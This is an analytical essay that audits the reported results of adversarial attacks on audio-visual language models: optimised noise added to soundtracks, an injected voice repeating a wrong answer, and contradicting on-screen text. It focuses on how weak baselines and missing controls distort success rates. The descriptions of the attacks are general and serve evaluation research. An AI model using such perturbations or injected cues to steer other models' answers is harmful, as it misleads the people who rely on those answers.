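The two strongest attacks pass, and the other five, including the vision-attention attack, fail. Without an attack, the model answers 1,912 of the 2,000 questions correctly and 88 incorrectly. If the vision-attention attack succeeds on 18.72% of the 1,912, then 358 of those answers become wrong and 1,554 stay correct. But an attacked accuracy of 92% means 1,840 correct answers, so another 286 answers would have had to change from wrong to correct, and only 88 were wrong to begin with.

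The figures for the hidden-states attack are inconsistent in the opposite direction. A success rate of 15.13% means that 289 answers were lost and 1,623 stayed correct. But an attacked accuracy of 79.5% means only 1,590 correct answers in total, 33 fewer than the success rate implies.

Rounding errors are too small to explain these failures. Five of the seven attacked accuracies are whole percentages, so the researchers may have rounded some of them more coarsely than the three printed decimals suggest. Even if each of those five accuracies were off by half a point, all five failing rows would still fail.

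Mixed-up rows in one of the tables wouldn't explain the mismatch either. The accuracies for vision attention and random attention both require a success rate below 9.5%, but the lowest printed for AVQA is 10.27%, so at least two rows won't match in any order.

The three small misfits more likely come from different samples. If Hussain and colleagues measured the success rates on one set of 2,000 questions and the accuracies on another, the two could easily disagree by a point or two. The gap for vision attention is too large for that explanation, because a success rate of 18.72% would put attacked accuracy between 77.7% and 82.1%, about ten points below the printed 92%. Random attention has a gap of similar size. In both cases, the success rate and the accuracy probably come from different versions of the sound, unless one of them is a copying error.

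The success rates are another hint that the samples differ. If 1,912 answers were correct at the start, each value of S must correspond to a whole number of lost answers. The two rates that passed the first test meet this condition, with 1,836 lost answers giving 96.03% and 1,704 giving 89.12%. Of the five that failed, only the vision-attention rate meets it. The hidden-states rate of 15.13%, for example, falls between the rates for 289 lost answers (15.12%) and 290 (15.17%). Rounding in the clean accuracy means the starting number could also be 1,911 or 1,913, but the other four rates still don't correspond to a whole number of lost answers.

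Mixing results from different runs would have large effects in this study because its success rates vary so much. Hussain and colleagues report nine runs of the answer-probability attack, with different numbers of training examples and lengths of preparation. The success rates range from 1.93% to 93.15%, and the 10.27% in the main results is one of the lowest. They also found that success depends on the random starting point, so they held it constant.

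The encoder attack's success rate also varies between experiments. In a separate test of the size limit, where each run continued until it stopped improving, the attack reached 49.2% with a limit of 0.3 and 73.51% with a limit of 1.0. Both are well below the 89.12% in the main results. Two of the attacks that fail the check did better when they targeted only some of the model's layers. The vision-attention attack reached 27.92% on layers 11 to 18, compared with 18.72% on all 28, and the hidden-states attack reached 32.85% on the first ten layers, compared with 15.13% on all of them.

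The paper contains at least one clerical error elsewhere. A table of the model's confidence in its answers defines each difference as the clean value minus the attacked value, but for MUSIC-AVQA the differences are positive only if the two column headings were switched by mistake. This doesn't affect the accuracies, but it makes a copying error in the other tables more plausible.

The mismatched figures affect any comparison among the four weaker attacks. Vision attention is the strongest of the four by success rate but the weakest by accuracy drop, at 3.6 points. Answer probability has the lowest success rate, and hidden states has the largest accuracy drop, at 16.1 points. The paper uses vision attention's 18.72% success rate to compare layers, but uses its 3.6-point drop as an example of a weak attack. The tables don't show which figure is right, so neither ranking is safe to cite.

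Hussain and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in July 2026 in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. According to its abstract, the study now covers four models instead of three and includes a test with simulated room acoustics, and the highest success rate is still 96%. The abstract mentions no correction to the earlier figures. Anyone citing one of the five inconsistent results should take it from the published version and repeat the check.

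### What the MUSIC-AVQA figures imply

All seven results on MUSIC-AVQA fall within their ranges, but this is limited evidence that they are correct, because the lower clean accuracy makes each range about 24 points wide. For the combined attack, any success rate from 7.1% to 31.0% would have fit. An error as large as the one for vision attention on AVQA could go unnoticed on MUSIC-AVQA.

Since the figures are at least compatible, the identities from the previous section can separate lost answers from gained ones.

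| Attack | Lost answers | Gained answers | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 11.1 points | 5.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Audio encoder | 10.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Answer probability | 8.7 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Hidden states | 8.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Audio attention | 7.9 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Random attention | 7.9 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Vision attention | 6.4 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The combined attack's 13.8% success rate corresponds to about 223 correct answers lost and 109 gained on 2,000 questions, a net loss of 114 answers, or 5.7 points. Estimating the success rate from the accuracies alone, with the shortcut 1 − A/C, would give 7.1%, about half the reported value.

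Wrong answers that become correct under attack also change how the attacks rank. The combined attack makes the largest number of correct answers wrong, but the answer-probability attack causes the largest drop in accuracy because it corrects the fewest mistakes. The audio-attention and random-attention attacks have the same success rate, 9.81%, but their accuracy drops differ by 1.1 points.

The combined attack corrected about 28% of the answers that were originally wrong, roughly twice the rate at which it made correct answers wrong (13.8%). One plausible reason is that the model had low confidence in many of its wrong answers, so a small disturbance could change them. If so, some of the correct answers that the attack changed may also have been low-confidence ones.

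The counts depend on the sample size, and the printed figures suggest that it was smaller than 2,000. With 2,000 questions and 80.7% clean accuracy, a success rate of 9.81% could not occur, because 158 lost answers would give 9.79% and 159 would give 9.85%. With 265 questions, 214 correct answers would give 80.75% clean accuracy, and losing 21 of them would give a success rate of 9.81%. All eight accuracies for MUSIC-AVQA, one clean and seven attacked, match a whole number of correct answers out of 265 if the decimals are cut off and not rounded. In the same way, five of the seven success rates match a whole number of lost answers out of 214, but those for the encoder and combined attacks do not.

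So many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, although only Hussain and colleagues could confirm the explanation. If there were 265 questions, the percentages would stay the same but would be based on much less evidence. Under the combined attack, the model would have lost about 30 correct answers and gained about 15. The 3-point drop for vision attention would be a net loss of eight correct answers.

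### Results without an accuracy pair

The accuracy comparison covers only the sounds prepared on AVQA and tested on VideoLLaMA2. For several other results, the paper reports only a success rate.

Hussain and colleagues also prepared three of the attacks on MUSIC-AVQA videos, and the encoder attack then reached an 89.07% success rate on that dataset. The question about the baseline is most pressing for this result, because the model is less accurate on MUSIC-AVQA than on AVQA. The paper reports attacked accuracies on MUSIC-AVQA only for the sounds prepared on AVQA videos, which barely worked there.

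Clean accuracy and S are enough to estimate the missing figure. Attacked accuracy must be at least C(1 − S) and can exceed that by at most 1 − C. These ranges assume that clean accuracy was again 80.7%:

| Attack prepared on MUSIC-AVQA | S on MUSIC-AVQA | Possible attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder | 89.07% | 8.8% to 28.1% |
| Hidden states | 55.32% | 36.1% to 55.4% |
| Answer probability | 16.60% | 67.3% to 86.6% |

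Accuracy under the encoder attack must have fallen by at least 52.6 points, so the claim about the baseline holds for this result too. The answer-probability attack is less clear because its success rate is consistent with either a 13-point fall in accuracy or a 6-point rise.

A missing attacked accuracy matters less on AVQA. For example, the answer-probability run that reached 93.15% also lacks one, but the same calculation puts it between 6.5% and 10.9%.

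Hussain and colleagues report neither clean nor attacked accuracy for Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni. The answer-probability attack, prepared separately on each model, succeeded on 5.10% and 4.40% of initially correct answers, respectively. The share of all questions that went from correct to wrong can't exceed this success rate, S, so accuracy fell by at most 5.1 and 4.4 points. Accuracy may also have risen, and we can't put a limit on the rise without knowing the clean accuracy. Hussain and colleagues also prepared the encoder attack on these models, but they report only how much it changed the encoders' output, not how many answers it changed.

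The SoundBreak abstract describes severe failures "across three state-of-the-art models", with success rates of up to 96%. The 96% is for VideoLLaMA2, but the highest rate the paper reports for either of the other two models is 5.10%.

The third gap is in the results for AVSD, a dataset of dialogues about videos of everyday activities at home. The model describes a video in its own words, a separate language model judges the description correct or incorrect, and a change from correct to incorrect counts as a success. The combined attack scores 59.48%, but the paper doesn't report how many descriptions the judge accepted without the attack. If the judge accepted 90%, the share accepted under attack must be between 36% and 46%, but if it accepted only 30%, that share could be anywhere from 12% to 82%.

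## How a weak baseline distorts attack results

In the AVQA results of Hussain and colleagues, the main model makes so few mistakes without an attack that these errors matter little. Many other models are far less accurate, and a low starting accuracy can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is. The attack looks stronger if the measure counts errors the model was already making, or lucky answers that any disturbance could have changed, and weaker if the model had little accuracy to lose. The same model can therefore seem fragile or robust depending on the measure.

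### A model that guesses

A simplified model of guessing shows how large these effects can be. Suppose every question has four options, as in AVQA. The model knows the answers to a share k of the questions, meaning that it still answers them correctly after a harmless change to the input. On the rest it picks an option at random and is right a quarter of the time. Its clean accuracy is

C = k + (1 − k)/4.

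Suppose an attack adds a sound that doesn't affect the questions the model can answer but makes it guess again on the rest. With k = 0.10 and 1,000 questions, the model can answer 100 and guesses on the other 900, getting 225 of those right by chance. That makes 325 correct answers, or 32.5%. When it guesses again, about 169 of the 225 lucky answers become wrong and about 169 of the 675 wrong answers become right, so accuracy is still 32.5%.

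The error rate under attack is 67.5%, but it was also 67.5% before the attack, so reporting clean accuracy is enough to show that the attack did not raise it. The attack success rate S can still mislead, even though it counts only initially correct answers in order to avoid this problem. Here, 169 of the 325 initially correct answers were lost, which gives an S of 52% for a sound that did no damage. This happened because the initially correct answers included lucky guesses, and three quarters of those guesses changed.

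With k = 0.94, the model guesses only 60 answers and gets 15 of them right by luck, so clean accuracy is 95.5%. The same sound makes it lose about 11 of those 15, so S is only about 1.2%.

A short formula covers the cases in between. Each initially wrong answer has a one-in-four chance of becoming right, so the gained answers amount to (1 − C)/4. Accuracy stays the same on average, so the lost answers must amount to (1 − C)/4 as well. Dividing by C gives

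S = (1 − C)/(4C).

For yes-or-no questions, a 2 replaces the 4.

| Clean accuracy | S from a harmless change, four options | S from a harmless change, yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| 95.6% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 40% | 37.5% | below chance |
| 25% | 75% | below chance |

A 25% attack success rate is strong evidence of damage when clean accuracy is 95%, but very weak evidence when it is 50%. Comparing clean and attacked accuracy distinguishes these cases, because a model that is only guessing again gains as many correct answers as it loses, so its accuracy stays the same.

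Hussain and colleagues' results on MUSIC-AVQA fall in the uncertain range. At their model's clean accuracy on that dataset, a harmless change could produce an S of 12% if every question were yes-or-no, not far below the combined attack's 13.80%. But the attack produced about twice as many lost answers as gained ones, whereas guessing again would produce equal numbers on average. On this reading, up to about half of the lost answers could have been lucky guesses, and the rest need another explanation.

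Researchers who attack only the questions a model first answered correctly cannot make this check. In the example with k = 0.10, they would keep the 325 correct answers and report a clean accuracy of 100%. Attacked accuracy on those questions would be 48%, an apparent drop of 52 points from a harmless sound. They would have removed all the questions on which gained answers could balance the losses. Requiring several models to agree, as Yin and colleagues did with five, reduces the problem, because five independent guessers would all pick the right option out of four on only about one question in a thousand.

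### How often real models change their answers

A real model usually doesn't guess at random. If it always gives its most probable answer, the same input produces the same output. Its answer is effectively a guess when it depends on details irrelevant to the question, such as the order of the options.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured this dependence in 41 language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They asked each question several times, rotating the options so that each one appeared once in every position, and counted the questions on which the model's choice changed. The more accurate a model was on a benchmark, the fewer of its choices changed, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Some of this is arithmetic. A model that changes its choice on a question gets at least one version of it wrong, so a model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can change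 its choice on at most 20% of them. The correlation also held where accuracy was too low for this limit to matter.

Within each benchmark, the answer changes were concentrated on questions where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities. This supports the idea that a harmless change can overturn many of a weak model's answers. The earlier *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) also found a strong link between the usual performance measures and how often answers change.

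The guessing model exaggerates how many answers a harmless change would disturb, because it treats every wrong answer as a guess. Real models can also be consistently wrong, and a harmless change won't disturb those answers. When Ok and colleagues steadied the models' choices by combining each order of the options with its reverse, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, and the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points.

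*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Chen and Ghadiyaram, 2026) reports a small test on videos with sound. The test added a reminder to the prompt telling Qwen2.5-Omni-7B not to follow spoken or written directions in the video about how to answer. On 1,585 four-option questions about unaltered videos, the reminder corrected 37 wrong answers and made 28 correct ones wrong, so accuracy rose slightly, from 48.71% (772 correct) to 49.27% (781 correct).

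If the reminder had been an attack, its S would have been 3.6% (28 out of 772), even though accuracy went up. Guessing again on every unknown question would have given an S of 26%. The reminder therefore overturned about a seventh as many answers as the guessing model predicts, though a loud sound might change more answers than an extra instruction does.

### When a model has little to lose

Lucky answers inflate the success rate, but a weak baseline also limits how far accuracy can fall. If an attack leaves a model guessing on every four-option question, accuracy falls to 25%, so the largest possible drop is C − 25%. Because of this floor effect, a model that starts near chance shows almost no drop in accuracy even when the attack does all the damage it can.

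| | Weak model (k = 0.10) | Strong model (k = 0.94) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 32.5% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy drop, harmless change | 0 points | 0 points |
| Accuracy drop, all knowledge destroyed | 7.5 points | 70.5 points |
| Error rate, harmless change | 67.5% | 4.5% |
| Error rate, all knowledge destroyed | 75% | 75% |
| S, harmless change | 52% | 1.2% |
| S, all knowledge destroyed | 75% | 75% |

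For the strong model, every measure differs by at least 70 points between a harmless change and one that destroys all the model's knowledge. For the weak model, the difference is 7.5 points in accuracy and 23 in S. A reader who sees only the accuracy drop could think the weak model is more robust, even though the attack has destroyed all its knowledge.

Chance can also hide a gap this small. A harmless change leaves accuracy the same on average, but in any one test accuracy can rise or fall by luck. For the weak model, it typically moves by about 1.8 points in a test of 1,000 questions and about 5.8 points in a test of 100. A 7.5-point drop would stand out in the larger test but could easily be luck in the smaller one.

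An attack that leaves the model guessing at random lowers accuracy only to chance level, but one that steers it towards particular wrong answers can push accuracy below chance, and in principle to zero. Even then, the weak model can lose no more than 32.5 points, which is all of its clean accuracy.

### Misleading speech added to videos

Chen and Ghadiyaram tested models with very different baselines in their main experiment. They mixed a synthetic voice into each video's soundtrack and left the picture unchanged. The voice repeats a wrong answer, such as "The answer is piano", for the length of the clip. Unlike the optimised sounds of Hussain and colleagues, this attack needs no access to the model's parameters. The 16 participants in a separate listening test noticed the added voice every time at the volume used in the main experiment.

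The attack is targeted, and the researchers drew the wrong answer at random for each question. They tested eight models:

- PandaGPT and ChatBridge, both from 2023
- Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Qwen3-Omni-30B
- four Gemini models from Google, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview

The questions came from three benchmarks. MMA-Bench has questions about objects in a video, some about the sound and others about the picture, with 49 possible labels. Only six of the eight models have results on MUSIC-AVQA. WorldSense has four-option questions about the video as a whole.

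For each combination of model and question type, Chen and Ghadiyaram report four figures, each the mean of three runs. Two are the clean and attacked accuracies. The other two are the share of answers that match the attacker's choice before the attack, which is the clean target rate, and the same share with the attack. These are the results on WorldSense, in order of clean accuracy:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Clean target rate | Targeted rate under attack |
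|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.27% | 37.22% | 9.53% | 43.41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.13% | 51.74% | 10.03% | 32.18% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-preview | 59.70% | 36.21% | 14.58% | 48.33% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 55.72% | 24.87% | 14.35% | 61.39% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 49.33% | 29.08% | 19.66% | 56.27% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 48.71% | 24.10% | 17.67% | 60.57% |
| ChatBridge | 33.57% | 31.36% | 27.42% | 29.82% |
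| PandaGPT | 29.48% | 29.40% | 25.27% | 25.75% |

Six of the models lose 15 to 32 points of accuracy and give the attacker's answer far more often. The two models with the lowest clean accuracy hardly change. Without the clean columns, a reader could conclude that PandaGPT resists misleading speech better than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The attack was weaker on the other two benchmarks. On MMA-Bench, the highest targeted rate was 34.93%, for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on questions about sound. The speech also lowered the same model's accuracy on questions about the picture alone, from 76.68% to 63.83%, although every frame was unchanged.

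### PandaGPT as a weak baseline

PandaGPT illustrates most of these distortions, so its results are worth seeing in full.

| Questions | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Clean target rate | Targeted rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSIC-AVQA, audio-visual | 34.93% | 34.93% | 29.02% | 29.12% |
| MUSIC-AVQA, audio | 64.41% | 64.46% | 26.73% | 26.96% |
| MUSIC-AVQA, visual | 35.98% | 35.93% | 10.04% | 10.98% |
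| WorldSense | 29.48% | 29.40% | 25.27% | 25.75% |
| MMA-Bench, visual | 28.75% | 18.54% | 0.00% | 0.76% |
| MMA-Bench, audio | 13.12% | 8.81% | 0.00% | 0.91% |

On the audio-visual questions of MUSIC-AVQA, PandaGPT's accuracy is 34.93% both with and without the misleading speech attack, so the measured change is zero. A paper that counted every incorrect prediction as a successful attack, as the wording of Wen and colleagues allows, would still report a success rate of 65%, because that is PandaGPT's error rate under attack.

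This way of counting can also reverse a comparison. On WorldSense, the attack lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy by 32.05 points and PandaGPT's by 0.08. But PandaGPT's error rate under attack is 70.6% and Gemini's is 62.8%, so comparing error rates would make PandaGPT look more vulnerable.

Chen and Ghadiyaram think PandaGPT appears resistant to the attack because it recognizes speech poorly. In their view, it has trouble interpreting audio, so a misleading sentence affects it no more than a truthful one would. A speech attack can work only on a model that understands speech to some degree.

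The targeted rate supports this explanation better than accuracy does. PandaGPT's accuracy on WorldSense is only 4.5 points above chance, so it would have changed little even if the voice had reduced the model to guessing. The targeted rate started at 25.27% and could have risen to 100%. A model this close to guessing should be easy to steer if it understands what the voice is telling it, but the rate rose by only half a point.

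On MMA-Bench, the added voice does affect PandaGPT, which complicates the explanation. Accuracy on questions about the picture falls by 10.21 points, more than a third of the model's clean accuracy, while the targeted rate stays below 1%. The voice seems to disrupt the model without conveying its message, which is consistent with a failure to recognise the words but not with the stronger claim that PandaGPT is immune to the attack.

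The two benchmarks also show that whether a baseline is weak depends on the chance level. PandaGPT starts at about 29% on both WorldSense and the visual questions of MMA-Bench. WorldSense has four options per question, so most of that accuracy could come from guessing, and under the guessing model PandaGPT knows only about 6% of the answers. MMA-Bench has 49 labels, which puts chance at about 2%, so nearly all of PandaGPT's accuracy there is above chance and can be lost. The benchmarks also differ in their questions and in what the voice says, so chance level may not explain the whole difference between the drop of 10.21 points on MMA-Bench and the drop of 0.08 on WorldSense.

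### The clean target rate

On MUSIC-AVQA's audio questions, PandaGPT gives the attacker's answer 26.73% of the time without the added voice and 26.96% of the time with it, a rise of only 0.23 points. A reader who saw only the second figure could wrongly conclude that the voice controls more than a quarter of the model's answers.

A model matches the attacker's choice by accident whenever it happens to make the same mistake. With four options and a randomly chosen target, about a third of its errors should do so, which gives a clean target rate of

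(1 − C)/3.

On WorldSense, this estimate is 23.5% for PandaGPT, 14.8% for Qwen3-Omni-30B and 10.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The measured rates are 25.27%, 14.35% and 9.53%. The clean target rate therefore grows as the baseline weakens, and reporting a targeted rate without it makes attacks on weak models look more effective than they are. Accidental matches are rarer when there are more possible answers. On MMA-Bench, which has 49 labels, no model's clean target rate exceeds 0.5%.

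Yes-or-no questions are the opposite extreme, because every error on them matches the target. The audio questions of MUSIC-AVQA seem to be close to this extreme. On clean inputs, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gives the correct answer 80.99% of the time and the attacker's answer 18.83% of the time, leaving only 0.18% for all other answers. Under attack, its targeted rate is 18.60%, which is slightly lower than on clean inputs but could be mistaken for a modest success if the clean rate were not reported. So the clean target rate can matter even for a fairly accurate model.

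Backdoor research has the same problem. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, examined an attack that changes only training labels. It makes an image classifier assign pictures from one class to another whenever they contain a certain pattern. To measure how often this happens through ordinary error, they trained classifiers on correct labels and showed them pictures with the pattern. The classifiers labeled about 0.1% of trucks as deer, but 6.1% of dogs as cats.

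Dey and Islam call this rate the "clean-label floor" and argue that success rates for different pairs of classes are not comparable without it. For example, a defence that brought the success rate down to 6% would have removed the dog-to-cat backdoor completely, but a truck-to-deer backdoor would still be working on some images. Similarly, *Hide in Plain Sight* (2024) used an attack on a model without a backdoor as its baseline. The clean-label floor is similar to the clean target rate, which Chen and Ghadiyaram measure on untouched videos. But Dey and Islam measure the floor with the pattern present, so it includes any confusion the pattern causes in a normal classifier.

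### Where the attacker's extra answers come from

Even with the clean target rate subtracted, a targeted result can overstate the harm to accuracy. On WorldSense, Qwen3-Omni-30B loses 30.85 points of accuracy, but its targeted rate rises by 47.04 points. The rise is 16 points larger than the loss, so some of it must have come from answers that were already wrong.

Every answer is correct, the attacker's chosen answer, or some other wrong answer, so the three shares add up to 100%. Chen and Ghadiyaram do not report the third share for this comparison, but subtracting the first two from 100% gives it.

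| WorldSense | Correct | Attacker's choice | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, clean | 55.72% | 14.35% | 29.93% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, attacked | 24.87% | 61.39% | 13.74% |
| Change in points | −30.85 | +47.04 | −16.19 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, clean | 69.27% | 9.53% | 21.20% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, attacked | 37.22% | 43.41% | 19.37% |
| Change in points | −32.05 | +33.88 | −1.83 |

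For Qwen3-Omni-30B, the missing 16.19 points are a net movement out of other wrong answers. The voice led the model to replace one wrong answer with another, which raises the targeted rate but does not lower accuracy further. The figure is net because some answers may have moved the other way, for instance from correct to a wrong answer that the voice did not name.

Gemini 3.7 Flash has the highest clean accuracy of the eight models on WorldSense. Under attack, its accuracy falls by 32.05 points and its targeted rate rises by 33.88. Other wrong answers fall by less than 2 points, so in net terms almost all of that rise matches the loss of correct answers. Its clean accuracy of 69% also leaves far more room for a fall than PandaGPT's 29%.

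On MMA-Bench, where the same Gemini model starts from an even higher baseline, the attack lowers its accuracy on questions about sound from 94.96% to 84.27% and raises the rate at which it gives the attacker's answer from 0% to 6.69%. The targeted rate understates the damage here because other wrong answers increase by another 4 points. With so few initial errors, the two accuracies confine S to between 11.3% and 16.6%, compared with 46% to 91% on WorldSense.

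Comparing the answers to each question with and without the attack removes the remaining uncertainty. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VisualTrust*, did this for eleven models that answer questions about videos. They added on-screen text that contradicts the picture on one fact and supports a particular wrong answer. Mean accuracy fell from 90.1% without the text to 51.9% with it. Of the answers that were correct without the text, 42.8% changed to the wrong answer the text supported, and only 0.6% changed to a different wrong answer.

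Lucky guesses can't account for this pattern. With three or four options per question, new guesses would have spread the lost answers across the wrong options, giving the one in the text a third to a half of them, but it received almost 99%. Zhu and colleagues also tried accurate text in the same style and position. With that text, fewer than 1.1% of the initially correct answers changed to the same wrong option in each of the 14 kinds of question they tested.

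## What the drop in accuracy can be attributed to

Hussain and colleagues attribute the combined attack's 91.8-point drop on AVQA "entirely" to the adversarial perturbation. The drop appeared when they added the sound, but adding it changed several things at once. It put a loud noise into the recording, covered part of the original soundtrack and involved a processing step that resets the volume. It may also have led the model to reply in a form that the scorer couldn't match to any option. Each of these could lower accuracy even if the sound hadn't been optimised against the model.

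A researcher can test each explanation with a separate control.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Any loud added sound | A control perturbation: a sound of the same size, not optimised against the model |
| Loss of the original soundtrack | Silence, or the soundtrack of another video |
| Changed preprocessing | The same processing steps with the perturbation set to zero |
| Scoring | A count of the answers the model gives, including any outside the options |

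If accuracy falls as far in one of the first three controls as under attack, the optimised sound has no special effect. Hussain and colleagues report none of these controls, but some of their other results, together with other researchers' tests on the same datasets, can partly replace them.

### A sound of the same size

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound but not video. They optimised a noise to push the audio encoder's output away from its normal value, much as SoundBreak's encoder attack does. They added this noise to 2,000 four-second speech recordings and asked the model to transcribe them, then repeated the test with random noise of comparable size as a control.

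The measure of attack success is based on perplexity, which is high when the model assigns its own output a low probability. An attack succeeds if the perplexity is higher than for 99% of recordings without noise, so the success rate without noise is 1% by definition.

| Size limit | No noise | Random noise | Optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 5.65% | 15.45% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 17.15% | 62.75% |

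Random noise succeeded 27% as often as the optimised noise at the larger size and 37% as often at the smaller size. Without this control, readers would have credited all of the optimised noise's successes to the optimisation.

Optimisation alone may not explain even the remaining 45.6 points at the larger size. Random noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 has only a third of the power of noise that is always at one of those limits, and optimised noise is often near the limits for much of its duration. A stricter control would match the power of the two sounds, and preferably their frequencies too.

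In SoundBreak, Hussain and colleagues by default started each perturbation from a recording of ringing bells, clipped to the size limit, and then optimised it. Testing the model with the unoptimised bells would have been a suitable control, because it would have shown how many answers the bells changed on their own.

### Perturbations that barely worked

SoundBreak does contain some accidental controls. Seven of its perturbations changed almost none of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers on AVQA.

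| Perturbation | S on AVQA |
|---|---|
| Audio encoder, prepared on MUSIC-AVQA | 2.30% |
| Hidden states, prepared on MUSIC-AVQA | 2.20% |
| Answer probability, prepared on MUSIC-AVQA | 2.00% |
| Answer probability, 100,000 steps on 10,000 examples | 2.16% |
| Answer probability, 200,000 steps on 20,000 examples | 1.93% |
| Answer probability, prepared on Qwen 2.5 Omni | 1.97% |
| Answer probability, prepared on Qwen 3 Omni | 1.80% |

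The last two rates come from a table that doesn't name the test dataset, but in that table VideoLLaMA2's rate for its own perturbation is 10.27%, the same as on AVQA.

These results make preprocessing an unlikely cause. After adding the perturbation, Hussain and colleagues divide the whole waveform by its largest value. This changes the volume of the recording and can enlarge the perturbation beyond its nominal limit. If a quiet recording peaks at 0.1 and the perturbation at 0.3, for example, their sum can peak at 0.4, and dividing by 0.4 raises the perturbation's peak to 0.75. The appendix describes this step only for altered audio, so the clean recordings may have skipped it. But the seven weak perturbations presumably went through it too and changed only about 2% of correct answers, so it can't explain much of a 96% success rate.

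The fourth perturbation in the table is one of a series that used the same 10,000 examples and had the same aim, but differed in the number of optimisation steps. The success rate rose from 2.16% after 100,000 steps to 78.82% after 200,000 and 93.15% after 500,000. This suggests that the optimisation accounts for the difference in success rate.

The main doubt is that the series could partly reflect volume, if the sound also grew louder during optimisation. Hussain and colleagues give distortion figures for the seven attacks in their main results but not for these weak perturbations. The encoder perturbation prepared on MUSIC-AVQA is a better control for loudness. It succeeded on 89.07% of initially correct answers there, so it was evidently strong enough to disrupt the model on that dataset, yet it did almost nothing on AVQA. However, its power relative to an AVQA soundtrack is unknown.

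### How loud the successful sounds are

Hussain and colleagues measure distortion in two ways. The first, SI-SNR, splits the altered recording into a part that matches the original waveform and a remainder, then compares their energies on a logarithmic scale:

SI-SNR = 10 · log₁₀(energy of the matching part / energy of the remainder).

At 0 dB the two energies are equal, and below 0 dB the remainder has more energy. The second measure, LPIPS, comes from image research. It uses a neural network to compare two pictures, in this case spectrograms of the sound, and a lower value means the two are more alike.

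| Attack prepared on AVQA | SI-SNR | Energy of remainder, relative to matching part | LPIPS | S on AVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | −11.48 dB | 14.1 times | 0.22 | 10.27% |
| Combined | −6.23 dB | 4.2 times | 0.14 | 96.03% |
| Audio encoder | −1.77 dB | 1.5 times | 0.08 | 89.12% |
| Vision attention | −1.02 dB | 1.3 times | 0.07 | 18.72% |
| Random attention | 0.05 dB | 0.99 times | 0.06 | 17.24% |
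| Audio attention | 0.33 dB | 0.93 times | 0.06 | 56.21% |
| Hidden states | 0.56 dB | 0.88 times | 0.06 | 15.13% |

The abstract reports success rates of up to 96% and adds that attacks can succeed at low distortion, defined as an LPIPS of at most 0.08 and an SI-SNR above 0 dB. However, the attack that reaches 96% meets neither limit. In its audio, the part that doesn't match the original soundtrack has four times the energy of the part that does. The most successful attack within both limits is audio attention, at 56%. Even these limits are loose, since at 0 dB the added material is about as strong as the soundtrack itself.

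The same figures are the study's best evidence that loudness alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. The answer-probability attack is the loudest of the seven by this measure but has the lowest success rate. If noise alone could ruin 96% of correct answers at −6.23 dB, a much louder noise should have ruined more than 10%. This argument holds only if the distortion figure and the success rate come from the same run, which isn't certain because the attack was run nine times and the study's tables contain mismatches.

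A test on the speech recogniser Whisper Large-v2 supports the argument. The answer-probability perturbation raised Whisper's word error rate on read speech by 97 percentage points, making the words almost unrecognisable to it, but VideoLLaMA2 still answered 85% of AVQA questions correctly under the same kind of perturbation. The combined attack raised Whisper's error rate by only 49 points but reduced VideoLLaMA2's accuracy to 3.9%. Masking the soundtrack is evidently not enough to cause such a drop.

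### Taking the soundtrack away

Another test is to remove the sound. If a model can still answer most questions without it, losing the sound can't account for a large drop in accuracy.

Kim and Seo (2025), in *Do Modern Video-LLMs Need to Listen?*, gave GPT-4o only the middle frame of each video, with no sound. In both of two runs, it correctly answered about 76% of AVQA questions and about 45% of MUSIC-AVQA questions. They then tested several models on the full datasets and again after removing the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly in both runs.

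| Model | Uses sound | AVQA, all | AVQA, remaining | MUSIC-AVQA, all | MUSIC-AVQA, remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | No | 86.6% | 59.3% | 60.3% | 45.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | No | 84.7% | 59.7% | 60.4% | 48.7% |
| LLaVA-Video | No | 85.0% | 57.6% | 60.2% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Yes | 90.0% | 68.3% | 45.7% | 32.4% |
| Kim and Seo's model | Yes | 89.4% | 70.0% | 79.5% | 69.2% |

In a more controlled comparison, Kim and Seo trained versions of one model with and without sound. Adding sound raised accuracy on AVQA from 90.8% to 91.6% and lowered it on MUSIC-AVQA from 81.3% to 80.7%. The training data included questions from both datasets, so the version without sound had a chance to learn to answer such questions without it.

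The weakest of the three silent models scores 84.7% on AVQA, 10.9 points below VideoLLaMA2's clean accuracy in SoundBreak. If VideoLLaMA2 without sound did about as well as that model, losing the soundtrack would explain roughly 11 points of the combined attack's drop and leave about 80 unexplained. This estimate is rough because a model that normally receives sound may do worse without it than a model that has never had it. The test sets also differ, since Kim and Seo could retrieve only about 9,000 AVQA questions and list an average video length of two minutes instead of the usual ten seconds.

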